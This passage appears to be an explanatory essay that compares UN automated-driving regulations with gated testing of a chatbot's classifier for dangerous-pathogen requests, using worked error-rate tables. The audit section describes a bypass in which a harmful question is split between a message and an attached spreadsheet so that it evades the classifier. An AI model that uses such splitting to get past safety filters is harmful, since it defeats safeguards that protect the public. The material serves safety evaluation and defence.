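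One objection is that the rules leave a great deal to judgment. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said they relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, whose *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the rules set no single performance threshold.

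Two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. The UN forum added the rules to two international agreements. Under one of them, countries accept each other's vehicles without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A manufacturer might therefore look for the most lenient authority, just as an AI developer might look for the most lenient regulatory sandbox.

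The rules do set a general standard that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, but this is hard to prove before release. If competent drivers had one serious crash every 10 million kilometres, a manufacturer's system would need to drive about 30 million kilometres without one to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, similarly regards the rules as a beginning and says the true test will be experience on the road.

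AI developers can also copy this approach only to a limited extent. A list of jailbreaks goes out of date faster than a catalogue of road hazards, because people search chatbots for weaknesses and post them online. Sidley says the draft took about ten years to finalise, and a chatbot's safeguards would change many times in that period.

### One classifier at every gate

For example, suppose a public chatbot uses a classifier to block requests for help with dangerous pathogens. The developer allows it to miss at most 1% of harmful requests and wrongly block at most 0.1% of legitimate ones. The classifier passes a gate only if the 95% upper bound on each error rate measured at that gate is within its limit.

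| Gate | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed cases | 12 of 3,000 (0.4%) | 10 of 20,000 (0.05%) | Pass |
| Replay | Not measured | 160 of 100,000 (0.16%) | Fail, so change the threshold |
| Both again with fresh cases | 64 of 8,000 (0.8%) | 80 of 100,000 (0.08%) | Pass |
| Sandbox, letting unchecked requests through | 2.8% | 0.08% | Fail |
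| Sandbox, blocking unchecked requests | 0.8% | 2.1% | Fail, so fix the delay |
| Shadow mode after the fix | Too few harmful requests to tell | 410 of 500,000 (0.082%) | Pass |
| Independent audit | 30% for one kind of attack | Not measured | Narrow the claim or retrain |

The constructed cases give upper bounds of about 0.65% for misses and 0.085% for false alarms, so the classifier passes comfortably. In the replay, real users set it off three times as often as the invented users did. Reviewers who read the 160 blocked requests might find, for example, that many came from students who had pasted in whole exam papers.

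The developer raises the score at which the classifier blocks a request, which halves the false alarm rate but doubles the miss rate. At the new miss rate, testing with 3,000 attacks would leave the upper bound at about 1.1%, so the developer uses 8,000 fresh attacks, which lowers the bound to just under 1%.

In the sandbox, the classifier takes too long to answer 2% of requests. If the chatbot lets these through, the miss rate becomes:

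0.02 + 0.98 × 0.008 ≈ 2.8%

If the chatbot blocks them instead, the false alarm rate becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0008 ≈ 2.1%

Changing the threshold can't fix this. Even if the developer accepted failing open, it would need to cut late answers to below about 0.2% of requests, and to fail closed it would need to cut them to below about 0.02%. The developer adds servers, and a load test of a million requests then produces only 20 late answers. Blocking those adds almost nothing to the false alarm rate, and a shadow-mode run on half a million live requests confirms this.

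The auditors then try an attack that isn't in the developer's test set, splitting a harmful question between a message and an attached spreadsheet, and 60 of their 200 attempts get through. If the classifier misses 0.8% of all other attacks, its overall miss rate exceeds the 1% limit once this method makes up more than about 0.7% of attacks. Attackers would soon use it far more often than that, because it works after three or four tries on average.

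Under the weakest-link rule, the good results on false alarms and delay don't compensate for the gap in attack coverage. The developer could make its claim true by narrowing it to typed messages, but the chatbot would still be unsafe unless the developer also disabled attachments or screened them in some other way.

Alternatively, the developer could retrain the classifier on attacks of this kind. This would produce a new classifier, so the developer would have to start testing again with constructed cases. The auditors should keep some of their attacks secret for the retest.

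### Which changes require new tests

Most changes a developer makes after release don't require repeating every test. The table gives reasonable starting points for the same classifier.

| Change | Return to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Constructed cases and replay | Both error rates change |
| Retrained classifier | Constructed cases, then every later gate | Training can fix one weakness and create another |
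| New version of the chatbot's model | Replay and sandbox, plus tests of all safeguards together | Replies change, and the model may refuse different requests |
| New servers, software or time limits | Sandbox | The verdicts may be the same but arrive late |
| New language, tool or type of attachment | The claim, then constructed cases | The old tests never covered it |
| New users or a new purpose | The claim, then replay or shadow mode | The mix of requests and the harm from errors may change |
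| Newly discovered jailbreak | Constructed cases, then an outside retest of the repair | Variants may still work |

If a component returns to an earlier stage and is changed, it should repeat any later gate whose result the change could affect. For instance, a new threshold doesn't alter the classifier's speed, so the developer can keep the load test result but should repeat a short shadow run.

Singh and colleagues warn that evidence decays when simulator settings, hosted services or software components change. Some of these changes happen without anyone deciding to make them, so a developer should record the version of everything a test depended on and rerun a sample of tests on a schedule. If the results differ but the classifier is the same, something else has changed.

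Frequent updates create a harder problem. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer retrains its classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, too often to repeat a month-long audit after each update. They therefore include these updates in the red-team test, so that the measured effort already reflects them. The developer keeps the red team's requests out of all other training to keep the test fair.

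A daily update can still go wrong, so besides rerunning known attacks, the developer should compare each new version's verdicts with those of the version the auditors tested, not just with the previous day's. If each update changed 0.1% of the verdicts, no single day's change would look alarming, but after a month up to 3% could be different. The developer could set a limit in advance, such as 1%, beyond which the auditors would retest the classifier.

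The UN rules require manufacturers to report serious events on the road, and regulators can use those reports to improve future tests. Likewise, when a harmful request gets past the classifier in live use, an AI developer can add that request to its collection of known failures.
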